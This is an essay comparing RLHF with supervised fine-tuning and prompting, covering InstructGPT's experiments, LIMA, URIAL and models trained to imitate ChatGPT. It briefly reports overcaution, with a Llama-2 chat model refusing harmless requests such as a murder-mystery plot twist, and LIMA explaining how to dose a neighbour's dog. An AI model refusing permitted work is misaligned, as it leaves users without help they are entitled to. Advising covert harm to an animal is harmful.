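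In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), the language-processing researcher Yoav Goldberg makes a related argument. Demonstrations contain only good answers, so the learner has to guess which of their features matter. A careless teacher can mislead it by leaving out an important example. If every demonstration is polite and three paragraphs long, the learner can't tell that politeness matters and length does not. A learner that can try a polite one-sentence answer and have it judged will soon find out, as long as the teacher judges truthfully.

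Swamy and colleagues doubt the usual explanation that reinforcement learning teaches a language model to recover from its mistakes, because the model cannot delete a token it has written. It could write a correction, but an answer without the mistake would normally score higher. Reinforcement learning can still make the mistake less likely, which is a smaller benefit than learning to recover.

A model can learn from bad answers without reinforcement learning, since every comparison includes a worse answer. One of Goldberg's readers asked in May 2023 whether a supervised loss on preferences could do this, and DPO is a method of this kind. Goldberg calls any training that relies on an outside score "reinforcement learning", so much of his argument supports feedback in general rather than reinforcement learning specifically.

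The argument also depends on where the verdicts come from. In the third step they come from the reward model, which was trained on earlier human comparisons, so the language model may be learning from guesses about mistakes that no person has seen. People correct those guesses only if they rank new answers from the improved model. Ouyang and colleagues collected some such rankings, but most of their comparisons involved supervised models. ChatGPT's repeated rounds fit the argument better. *Large Language Model Post-Training* likewise says that preference training on current answers exposes ranking errors that a fixed set of comparisons can hide, but only among the kinds of answer the model produces.

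### Scoring the whole answer

Next-word prediction scores the model on each token of a demonstration without accounting for how much that token matters. Suppose a contractor writes "Ask your doctor, because this dose is unsafe." The model gives "doctor" and "physician" a probability of 0.5 each, and later gives "safe" and "unsafe" 0.5 each. Each choice adds 0.69 to the loss. A rater would care a great deal whether the answer said "safe" or "unsafe" but hardly at all whether it said "doctor" or "physician", and a reward model that scores the whole answer can learn that difference.

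The supervised InstructGPT model gives this argument some support. As it trained, its loss on held-out demonstrations got worse while raters' opinions of its answers improved, so predicting a contractor's next word was clearly not the same goal as writing a good answer.

Goldberg considers a similar argument, that imitation penalizes a model for good answers worded differently from the demonstration. He finds it intuitive but not very convincing, because supervised training works well in practice. With enough demonstrations, some contractors will write "doctor" and others "physician", while nearly all of them will get the warning right. A single score for the whole answer also has the drawback of not showing which parts were good or bad, so the training algorithm has to work this out from many samples.

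DPO complicates the argument further because it also learns from whole answers, but its implicit score is a sum of one term for each token. Swamy and colleagues compared this kind of score with an ordinary reward model, which scores the complete answer with a single number. With the same starting model and the same comparisons, the ordinary reward model was better at predicting preferences outside the training data. Judging the answer as a whole seems to have some benefit, at least for summaries.

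### Asserting what the writer knew

The last argument, which people at OpenAI stressed most in public, is about truthfulness. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that supervised training misleads the model because the ideal answer depends on the model's knowledge, while a demonstration reflects a person's knowledge.

According to The Decoder, Schulman described the network in his Berkeley talk as containing a kind of graph of facts from pretraining. Fine-tuning the model to answer "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with "Sci-Fi" teaches it to output a fact it already has. But if a demonstration gives "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and that name was not in the pretraining data, the model learns to produce a plausible name when it lacks the fact, even though the demonstration is correct.

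Goldberg describes two possible outcomes when a demonstrated answer relies on a fact the model lacks. The model may simply memorise the answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions, or it may generalise and learn to make things up. Contractors cannot avoid such examples because they cannot see which facts a model has. Goldberg expected the same problem for anyone who trained a different model to imitate ChatGPT's answers, because the two models would lack different facts.

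A reward could teach the model when to say "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −2. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above two thirds. The trainer doesn't need to know which facts the model has learned. This works only if the network has a usable signal of its own uncertainty, and Schulman thought it did, at least for simple questions. He would still have used demonstrations to teach the model how to express doubt or challenge a premise, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

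The reward OpenAI used differed from this. OpenAI admitted that there was no source of truth during reinforcement learning. If raters can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, both earn the same reward, and guessing always earns more than saying "I don't know". Schulman also pointed out that a ranking shows which answer is better but not by how much. Suppose 95 per cent of raters prefer a correct answer to "I don't know", and 95 per cent prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer. Under the reward model's formula, both differences in score are log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, so the model should answer whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure. That threshold would be the same for a film title and for the dose of a medicine, because the differences in score measure how consistently raters choose, not how much harm an error does.

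Supervised training could also teach a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, so Goldberg goes too far when he concludes that truthful answers to such questions require reinforcement learning. Developers could ask the model each question many times and write "I don't know" as the demonstration for those it doesn't usually get right, although they would need correct answers to check against. Goldberg also concedes that reinforcement learning cannot reward "I don't know" if the model never says it, and that either method might teach a model to say it too often.

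One reader of the essay objected to its whole argument on the grounds that, in the InstructGPT paper, the supervised models made things up less often than the models trained with PPO. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model and that the margin was small. However, the measure covers tasks such as summarising, where making things up means adding information that is not in the text provided. Goldberg had set such tasks aside and made his argument only for questions that a model must answer from memory. The result is therefore some evidence against any general claim that RLHF reduces invention, but it hardly tests his argument.

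## The InstructGPT experiment

Most of the evidence on whether comparisons helped in practice comes from the InstructGPT study. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 in several ways and had people compare the answers. All the versions started from the same pretrained models, so newer web text, longer pretraining or a better network cannot explain differences between versions of the same size.

The relevant gap for judging the preference stage is between the supervised model and the model after PPO, but those two models differed in more than the use of human comparisons.

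### Contractors, prompts and models

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Applicants took a test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. OpenAI looked for people who agreed with its researchers about 75 per cent of the time and scored at least 6 out of 7 for their writing, so the contractors' preferences were probably fairly close to the researchers' from the start. Nineteen contractors answered a demographic survey. Three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 per cent each.

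The contractors also wrote many of the training prompts, but their share differed greatly between stages:

| Stage | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The 11,295 prompts cover fewer than 11,295 distinct tasks, because OpenAI made some of them from the same material. A contractor would write one instruction with several worked examples, and OpenAI would turn it into several prompts by changing which examples it showed. The ranking data contains far more comparisons than prompts. Ranking four answers per prompt would produce about 199,000 pairs, and ranking nine would produce about 1.2 million, before OpenAI dropped the ties.

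The customers had typed their prompts into the Playground, a web page for trying OpenAI's models, while using an early InstructGPT model that OpenAI had trained only on demonstrations. OpenAI kept at most about 200 prompts per customer and divided the data by customer, so nobody whose prompts appeared in the test set had contributed to training. The test set had 3,196 prompts, fewer than two per customer on average, which kept a few heavy users from dominating the results.

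Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. At each size they compared plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix, the supervised model, and models trained with PPO, with and without the pretraining term. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (such as whether it attempted the right task) and ranked the answers. The main measure was how often raters preferred a model's answer to the 175-billion-parameter supervised model's answer. OpenAI chose that model as the baseline because it performed near the middle of the group.

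### GPT-3 against InstructGPT

Raters liked plain GPT-3 least, then GPT-3 with the prefix, then the supervised model. They liked the two PPO versions most, and about equally. In direct comparisons between the largest models, raters preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 ± 3 per cent of the time and to GPT-3 with the prefix 71 ± 4 per cent of the time.

The reward model's formula for turning score differences into probabilities can be reversed to give a rough comparison of the two results. A win rate of 85 per cent corresponds to a score difference of log(0.85/0.15), or 1.73, and 71 per cent corresponds to 0.90. A well-chosen prefix therefore closed about half the score gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT without any further training.

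In the study's best-known result, raters preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the largest GPT-3, which has about 135 times as many parameters. The extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computation used for pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks.

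The small model won because it did what the prompt asked more often than GPT-3 did, not because it was more capable. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, the smallest InstructGPT scored 55.9 per cent with worked examples in the prompt, against 79.1 per cent for the largest GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the test prompts were unfair to GPT-3, since customers had written them for a model that already followed instructions. They repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, which more often set up a text for the model to continue. The results did not change significantly, although InstructGPT did slightly worse at the larger sizes. This second evaluation addresses the problem well, and better than the prefix alone would, because its prompts came from people who had been trying to get something useful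 out of GPT-3.

Another worry is that InstructGPT might have learned the tastes of its contractors, since those who judged the final answers had also supplied the training data. OpenAI hired a second group from the same two companies, without the screening test, and used none of their judgements for training. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. OpenAI also divided its training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for raters whose choices were in the training data, so they had fitted individual raters' tastes only slightly.

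Neither check involved the customers themselves. The second group were also contractors working from OpenAI's instructions, and no contractor could see why a customer wanted an answer. Raters marked the intent as unclear in 7.9 per cent of the test prompts. The customers were not typical users either. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted people from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, so early users came partly from the employees' social and professional networks. The objection that raters are not users therefore still applies, even though the result doesn't depend on one particular set of raters.

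The raters who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, and the second group agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. This may look too low for the results to mean much, but random disagreement pulls win rates towards 50 per cent, so it tends to hide a real difference. Suppose one answer in each pair is truly better and every rater independently spots it with probability q. Two raters then agree with probability

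q² + (1 − q)² = 0.726,

which gives q = 0.84. A model that wrote the better answer to every single prompt would win only 84 per cent of the time. In reality, GPT-3's failures were probably easier to spot than the average difference, and some disagreements are about taste, where neither answer is simply better. But the level of agreement is no reason to think that the study exaggerated InstructGPT's lead.

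### Fine-tuning on public datasets

Perhaps any training on instructions would have done as well. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language-processing datasets that researchers had rewritten as instructions. Each run used about a million examples, and the reward model's scores decided which checkpoint to keep. (The full T0 collection has 96 million examples, so OpenAI's version was not the same as the published T0 model.)

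Raters scored the FLAN and T0 models above plain GPT-3, about level with GPT-3 with the prefix, and below the supervised model. InstructGPT beat FLAN in 78 per cent of direct comparisons and T0 in 79 per cent, each plus or minus 4 percentage points. The chosen FLAN and T0 checkpoints had each trained on 896,000 examples, about 70 times the number of contractor demonstrations. Training on more of these examples would probably not have helped, because the reward model's scores for FLAN stopped rising after about 400,000.

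Ouyang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the kinds of task in public datasets. Researchers build these datasets around tasks that a program can mark, such as classifying a text or answering a question with a known answer. Classification and question answering made up only about 18 per cent of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. Ouyang and colleagues also suspect that public datasets lack variety.

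The comparison is strong evidence that the content of the training examples matters. It does not particularly support PPO, since the supervised model also outperformed FLAN and T0. It also complicates the comparison between the supervised model and InstructGPT. If training on the kinds of prompts customers send matters so much, the preference stage had a large advantage, because most of its prompts came from customers.

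### Invented facts, truthfulness and toxicity

Raters found that InstructGPT attempted the requested task and kept to explicit limits, such as "two paragraphs or less", more often than GPT-3. They also found its language better suited to a customer assistant. It still had trouble with requests that combined several constraints, such as one for a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

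On summaries and similar tasks, InstructGPT also added information that was not in the prompt less often than GPT-3 did, 21 per cent of the time against 41 per cent. OpenAI's blog post announcing the models gives slightly different figures and includes the supervised model, with rates of 41.4 per cent for GPT-3, 7.8 per cent for the supervised model and 17.2 per cent for InstructGPT. On this measure, the demonstrations produced the whole improvement, and the model did worse after the preference stage than the supervised model had.

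The length of the demonstrations may be part of the reason. Half of the demonstrations for contractor-written prompts were no longer than 18 tokens, or roughly a dozen words, and a model that imitates such short answers has little room to add anything. If raters preferred fuller answers, the preference stage would have made the answers longer and given the model more chances to invent something. The study didn't test this explanation.

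The results for truthfulness are less clear. In their introduction, Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA "about twice as often" as GPT-3. In their results section, they call the improvement "small but significant". The second description rests on human ratings, whereas the first is closer to the scores from an automatic grader:

| Share of answers graded true and informative, largest models | GPT-3 | Supervised | InstructGPT |
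|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot questions and answers | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |
| The same, with an instruction to be careful and reply "I have no comment" if unsure | 24.2% | 20.6% | 31.5% |

The automatic scores vary greatly with the prompt, and they also overstated the gains from PPO. In their acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, who had created TruthfulQA with Jacob Hilton, for pointing out the overstatement. Ouyang and colleagues wrote only "more often" in the introduction to the version published at the NeurIPS conference. "Small but significant" is therefore the better description, although the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

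The automatic scores are weak evidence for the preference stage, because the grader scored the PPO models in particular too high. If the scores were reliable, they would be strong evidence, since the supervised model hardly improved on GPT-3.

Toxicity depended on what the prompt told the model to do. When the prompt contained no instruction, an automatic tool gave the largest GPT-3 and InstructGPT almost the same toxicity score, 0.231 and 0.234. When the prompt asked for a respectful continuation, InstructGPT scored 0.196 and GPT-3 scored 0.233. When it asked for biased and offensive language, InstructGPT's score rose to 0.400, compared with 0.285 for GPT-3. So fine-tuning made the model follow instructions more closely rather than making it less toxic in general. The supervised model scored 0.199 with the respectful prompt, so the preference stage contributed almost nothing to the reduction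 in toxicity there.

### The alignment tax

Fine-tuning also made GPT-3 worse at some tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that developers accept in return for a model that does what people want. They measured it on public tests of reading, translation and common sense. The table gives the largest models' scores when the prompt included worked examples. The tests use different scales, but higher is always better.

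| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO with pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation from French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO alone caused large losses in reading and translation. Adding the pretraining term, with eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote, returned SQuADv2 to GPT-3's level and raised HellaSwag above it, but translation and DROP recovered only in part. Without worked examples in the prompt, scores recovered much less. On DROP in that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5, PPO alone 13.1, and PPO with the pretraining term 15.2. Most of that loss was already present in the supervised model, which scored 15.8.

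OpenAI also tried to solve the problem with a stronger KL penalty. In tests on the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the usual strength did not fully restore the scores, and it greatly reduced the reward. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the model's answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect skills those prompts rarely require.

Given these losses, InstructGPT can't have won because fine-tuning had made it better at everything. Some abilities also had little effect on the raters' verdicts. PPO without the pretraining term scored nearly 18 points lower than GPT-3 on SQuADv2, yet raters liked it about as much as the version with the term. Questions about a supplied text made up only 2.6 per cent of customers' prompts, so a decline there would barely change the average. A company that used GPT-3 mainly to answer questions about documents might reasonably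 have preferred a different model.

### How much the preference stage added

Win rates were measured against the supervised model, so its own rate is 50 per cent by definition, and the size of the last step is the amount by which InstructGPT's rate exceeds that. Ouyang and colleagues plot the win rates in charts and give the largest InstructGPT's rate in the text as 73.4 per cent, plus or minus 2, though the NeurIPS version omits the sentence with this figure. Both groups of raters preferred the PPO models to the supervised model.

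Other results in the study do not fit this figure very well. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 with the prefix 71 per cent of the time, and the supervised model ranked above GPT-3 with the prefix, so InstructGPT should beat the supervised model less than 71 per cent of the time. The margins of error overlap, so this discrepancy alone could be chance, but the results for FLAN and T0 raise the same doubt. They won 29.8 and 26.8 per cent of the time against the baseline. Under the reward model's formula, InstructGPT should then have beaten them 87 and 88 per cent of the time, but it won only 78 and 79 per cent of the direct comparisons.

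Those direct comparisons imply that InstructGPT would beat the supervised model about 58 to 60 per cent of the time. (Oddly, Ouyang and colleagues describe FLAN and T0 as only "slightly worse" than a baseline that beat them about 70 per cent of the time.) The direct comparisons may have used different prompts or raters, and real preferences don't have to follow the formula, so the 73.4 per cent figure isn't necessarily wrong, but it is less secure than the 85 per cent for the whole pipeline. Measured in score differences, the last step would account for about a quarter of the improvement from GPT-3 to InstructGPT if the win rate were 60 per cent, and nearly three fifths if it were 73.4 per cent.

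*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) used a different method and found a much smaller gain from the last step of training. Assessors preferred a model trained on curated demonstrations to the baseline by 51.3 to 14.4 per cent, with the rest judged ties or failures by both models. Further training on preference pairs with DPO put the model slightly ahead of the demonstration-only model, but the lead was statistically inconclusive. The study concerned normative behaviour rather than general helpfulness and didn't use PPO, so it is weak evidence about InstructGPT, but it does show that training on comparisons doesn't always produce a clear gain.

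Some differences between the supervised model and InstructGPT are unrelated to comparisons, though several are probably minor. OpenAI started PPO from a separate model rather than from the supervised baseline. This model had made two passes through the demonstrations instead of 16, with 10 per cent pretraining text mixed in. Ouyang and colleagues report that PPO's results did not seem sensitive to this choice.

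OpenAI also used different methods to choose the final supervised and PPO models. It chose the supervised model using the reward model, which works slightly against InstructGPT because it makes the baseline stronger. It chose among the PPO models using raters' scores. Picking the best of several models on noisy ratings tends to overstate how good the winner is, but OpenAI tried only two learning rates at the largest size, so it had few models to choose from.

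InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 12 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, partly because mixing in pretraining text roughly doubled the training time. More passes through the same 13,000 demonstrations would probably have achieved little, since OpenAI had already tuned the number of passes for the supervised model.

The quality of the demonstrations is a more serious concern, because a supervised model that imitates hurried answers is easy to outperform. In one example from the training data, the task is to write a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed courgettes. The contractor's answer is a single line of ingredients that begins with "ucchini". InstructGPT's answer is a proper list with quantities, although it starts with a baking instruction that is not in the recipe.

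Sharma et al. (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, studied feedback in which a model rather than a person judges the answers. They found that plain supervised fine-tuning on answers from GPT-4 did better than existing methods that add a feedback stage, and that the gains from feedback varied a great deal with the base model and the method of evaluation. OpenAI had no GPT-4 to write its demonstrations in 2021, and human comparisons may give different results, but the finding suggests that better demonstrations could have produced part of the improvement that the preference stage brought to InstructGPT.

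The amount and source of the human data remain the largest problem. The supervised model was trained on demonstrations for 1,430 customer prompts. InstructGPT also used rankings for 26,584 customer prompts and reinforcement learning on 31,144, and the test consisted entirely of customer prompts. Its advantage over the supervised model therefore combines the effects of comparisons, more human work and much more exposure to the kinds of request in the test, and none of the baselines separates these effects. A better control would have been a supervised model trained on demonstrations for tens of thousands of customer prompts. Writing those demonstrations would probably have cost more than ranking existing answers. That is a practical argument for comparisons, but it does not show that they teach a model something demonstrations cannot.

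## How far supervised examples and prompting go on their own

OpenAI never compared InstructGPT with a supervised model trained on consistently excellent demonstrations. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), from Meta and several universities, built such a model by fine-tuning a base model on only 1,000 prompts and carefully chosen answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Crowd workers on the whole preferred its answers to those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that the preference stage was unnecessary.

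The experiment tested what Zhou and colleagues call the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The hypothesis is that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, fine-tuning in the earlier worked example would do little more than shift the weight towards question-and-answer pages, so a few examples should be enough.

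Comparisons could still be useful if the hypothesis is true, because RLHF could itself be a way of choosing a format, perhaps a better one than demonstrations. To conclude that the preference stage was unnecessary, one also has to assume that people can write good examples of the right format as easily as they can recognise it.

### A thousand chosen answers

Zhou and colleagues started from the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta. They took 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange sites, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 pieces of short fiction from Reddit. They wrote answers to another 200 prompts themselves and adapted 50 examples from a public collection of language tasks. The prompts were varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. The answers averaged about 685 tokens, far longer than the typical InstructGPT demonstration.

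For the test, crowd workers saw two answers to each of 300 new prompts and chose the better one or called it a tie. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better in 65 per cent of cases against text-davinci-003, 58 per cent against Google's Bard, 46 per cent against Anthropic's Claude and 43 per cent against GPT-4.

These figures count ties in LIMA's favour. LIMA's answer was as good as or better than Bard's in 58 per cent of comparisons, but Bard's was better in the other 42 per cent, and Zhou and colleagues count Bard as the stronger model. LIMA did win more often than text-davinci-003, which won only 35 per cent of the time.

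LIMA and the model it beat had different base models, so LLaMA's pretraining may explain part of LIMA's lead. Zhou and colleagues also didn't test whether preference training would improve LIMA. Their best-controlled comparison was with Alpaca, for which they fine-tuned the same LLaMA model on 52,000 examples. Raters preferred LIMA, which shows that a few good demonstrations can beat many mediocre ones.

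Further tests on a smaller LLaMA support this. ChatGPT scored each model's helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the score by about half a point, and varied questions worked better than how-to questions alone. Using up to 16 times as many examples from the same source made no difference. If this also held for GPT-3, OpenAI would have gained more from better answers to more varied prompts than from more demonstrations of the same kind.

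LIMA still relied partly on people's judgements of answers, although it did not use RLHF in the narrow sense. Of its 1,000 training examples, 550 had already passed a public vote on quality. These were Stack Exchange answers with at least 10 net votes and fiction from Reddit's most upvoted posts. Zhou and colleagues also chose the final version of the model by reading its answers to 50 prompts kept out of training, because its loss on held-out text rose as its answers improved, as had happened with InstructGPT.

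The model was weakest in conversation. In 6 out of 10 live chats, it failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 example dialogues and trained it again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2 to 76.1 per cent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. The added dialogues were all demonstrations, and the result fits Fedus's remark that conversational data had a big effect on ChatGPT.

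LIMA was also less reliable than a commercial product. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet, the model recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. Zhou and colleagues concede that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often produce a weak answer. A test with one answer to each of 300 prompts is a poor measure of such failures, which matter much more in a service with millions of users.

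### A prompt instead of training

If fine-tuning only selects a format, a good prompt might do the same. Askell, Bai and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a year before ChatGPT. Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations, 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They put this text before each user's request to base models with up to 52 billion parameters.

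The prompt was enough to make the models behave like assistants. Although none of its 14 conversations included a refusal, the models often avoided harmful behaviour. The prompt did little damage to the largest models' other abilities and improved their programming scores. In about 6,000 comparisons, people's ratings rose with model size, up to 13 billion parameters. A prompt with only one conversation seemed to do worse than the full prompt.

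Askell and colleagues write that people significantly preferred prompted models, but their human tests didn't include a model without a prompt, so the ratings only compare longer prompts with shorter ones and larger models with smaller ones. They left out the unprompted model because it probably would not have kept to the dialogue format, which is a sign of how hard base models were to use in 2021.

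They also made the prompt's effect permanent through "context distillation", which trains the model to assign the same probabilities without the prompt as it originally did with it. Raters preferred the prompted original to the distilled model only about 53 per cent of the time. In principle, a developer could have produced a usable assistant from 14 conversations, without collecting any comparisons.

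Askell and colleagues still regarded prompting as a baseline with significant limits. They worried that a prompted model might only imitate a blend of its training text, and so never exceed the quality of that text. It might also sound honest without being honest about itself, for example by implying that it could book a flight. In the same paper, they found that models trained on ranked preferences were much better than models trained by imitation at telling which of two answers people would rank higher. They didn't test whether this better judgment led to better writing.

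Anthropic's study had no RLHF model to compare with the prompted assistant. The closest comparison from the period is OpenAI's test of InstructGPT against GPT-3 with a prompt prefix. A prompt as long as Anthropic's might have done better than that prefix.

### Which words fine-tuning changes

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for direct evidence of the superficial alignment hypothesis. They had a tuned model, Llama-2-chat, answer 1,000 prompts. For each token in an answer, they gave its base model the prompt and the answer up to that point, then checked how highly it ranked the token Llama-2-chat had chosen.

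The base model ranked the tuned model's token first 77.7 per cent of the time, and among its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. Most of the remaining tokens belonged to greetings, transitions, lists and warnings, such as "Hello", "Thank", "However", "Here", "cannot", "sorry" and the beginning of "Remember". In an answer about the smallest dog breed, the word "Chihuahua" and the facts about the breed's size were mostly the base model's first choice. The two models differed more at the start of an answer than later.

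This is good evidence that the facts came from pretraining, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning matters little. The tuned model had written all the text that the base model saw, so it had already chosen to answer. After "Thank you for asking! The", for example, the context already indicates an answer rather than a worksheet. A small share of tokens can also determine the rest. In a 200-token answer, a rate of 7.8 per cent means about 16 tokens outside the base model's top three, and one of them may be the "cannot" that begins a refusal. Zhang and colleagues' later work on mathematics, described above, supports the same conclusion.

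The measure doesn't separate RLHF from supervised fine-tuning either, so it can't show that RLHF is the more superficial of the two. Lin and colleagues repeated the test on Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which had only supervised fine-tuning, and found similarly few shifted tokens and many of the same words.

Lin and colleagues then wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, called URIAL, with general instructions and three example answers. GPT-4 rated the models' responses from 1 to 5. For helpfulness, the base version of Llama-2-70B scored 3.70 with a plain template and 4.72 with URIAL, while the RLHF version scored 4.50. For Llama-2-7B the three scores were 3.05, 4.22 and 4.10. On these ratings, the base models prompted with URIAL scored higher for helpfulness than the versions that had gone through both stages of fine-tuning. GPT-4's judgements agreed with human comparisons 87.8 per cent of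 the time.

Part of the reason may be that Meta had also trained its chat models to be safe, and they sometimes refused harmless requests. One declined to suggest a plot twist for a murder mystery. URIAL's success therefore doesn't show that a preference stage aimed at helpfulness would have added nothing. Lin and colleagues also say that fine-tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and tasks in which a model has to act.

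### Where prompting falls short

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested URIAL on more models using MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. The tuned version had a higher average score than URIAL for all nine base models. On the first turn alone, URIAL did better for two of them, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their study.

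| Model | First turn, base with URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, base with URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The gap was largest on the second turn, probably because URIAL's examples are all single exchanges. Adding two-turn examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, but the tuned version scored 7.73. Weaker second-turn answers are a serious drawback for a product like ChatGPT, where people ask follow-up questions.

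Some of URIAL's success also came from the sampling settings. With a temperature of zero and a penalty for repetition, the base version of Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL, compared with 8.06 for the tuned version. The tuned model did about equally well with every setting tested, whereas the base model's performance depended on the settings. That reliability makes the tuned model more helpful, because ordinary users don't adjust sampling settings.

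Other results support the hypothesis. Zhao and colleagues removed the questions from URIAL's examples and left only the answers, and the first-turn score hardly changed (6.94 instead of 6.99 for Mistral-7B v0.2). When they paired the questions with answers from a different kind of task, the score fell to 4.13, well below the score with no examples. The model seems to have learned mainly from the style of the answers, and an unsuitable style lowered its score.

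With the same set of up to 50 examples, prompting and supervised fine-tuning did about equally well on Mistral's first-turn answers. Beyond that, prompting stopped improving, while fine-tuning kept getting better and, with 4,000 examples, almost matched the official tuned model. Fine-tuning also improved second-turn answers, although the examples contained only single exchanges. These gaps are an argument for training on demonstrations rather than putting them in a prompt, but they don't show that prompting fell short because it lacked preference data.

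### Copying ChatGPT

After ChatGPT came out, many developers trained their own models to imitate its answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how well this worked. They used only supervised learning, fine-tuning GPT-2 and LLaMA models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online and other public collections of its answers. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

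But imitation training lowered accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, from 17 to 10 per cent for LLaMA 7B and from 20 to 15 per cent for LLaMA 13B. ChatGPT scored 31 per cent. The training changed the style of the answers almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13 per cent of the time and the imitation model 81 per cent. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. Asked to compare two reinforcement learning algorithms, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely wrong.

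Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model gets most of its capabilities from pretraining, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mostly teaches it to extract knowledge it gained there. This agrees with the first half of the superficial alignment hypothesis. But fine-tuning can also teach a narrow skill. The 13B model reached 27 per cent after fine-tuning on about 6,000 examples in the style of Natural Questions.

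The study also weakens the main evidence for LIMA. Crowd workers without expert knowledge may miss factual errors in a confident, well-organised answer, and LIMA's training examples were deliberately uniform in style. Some of LIMA's lead over text-davinci-003 may therefore come from presentation. The same objection applies to the human preferences for InstructGPT, so it doesn't favour RLHF.

Imitating other models also complicates the claim that supervised training is enough. If a developer trains a model on ChatGPT's answers, the method is supervised, but RLHF has already influenced the examples. Vicuna, which Lin and colleagues studied, was trained this way. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) used no fine-tuning, but its prompts drew on 9,716 answers from GPT-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model, partly because their style was more consistent.

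Even URIAL relies on ChatGPT to some extent. Lin and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT often answers with lists, which they attribute to a reward model trained on human feedback, and they structured their examples the same way. This seems to have helped, since Llama-2-7B's helpfulness score rose only from 3.05 to 3.32 with plainer example answers, compared with 4.22 for URIAL, though URIAL also added general instructions. A prompt can reproduce a format that people like once someone has found it, but in 2021 OpenAI could not copy ChatGPT's format because ChatGPT did not exist yet.

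LIMA is less open to this objection because people wrote its examples. But LIMA dates from 2023, when several successful assistants were already available as examples of how to answer well. The conversations that Askell and colleagues wrote in 2021 are the best evidence here that people could describe a helpful assistant without having seen ChatGPT.

### Why GPT-3 might have responded differently

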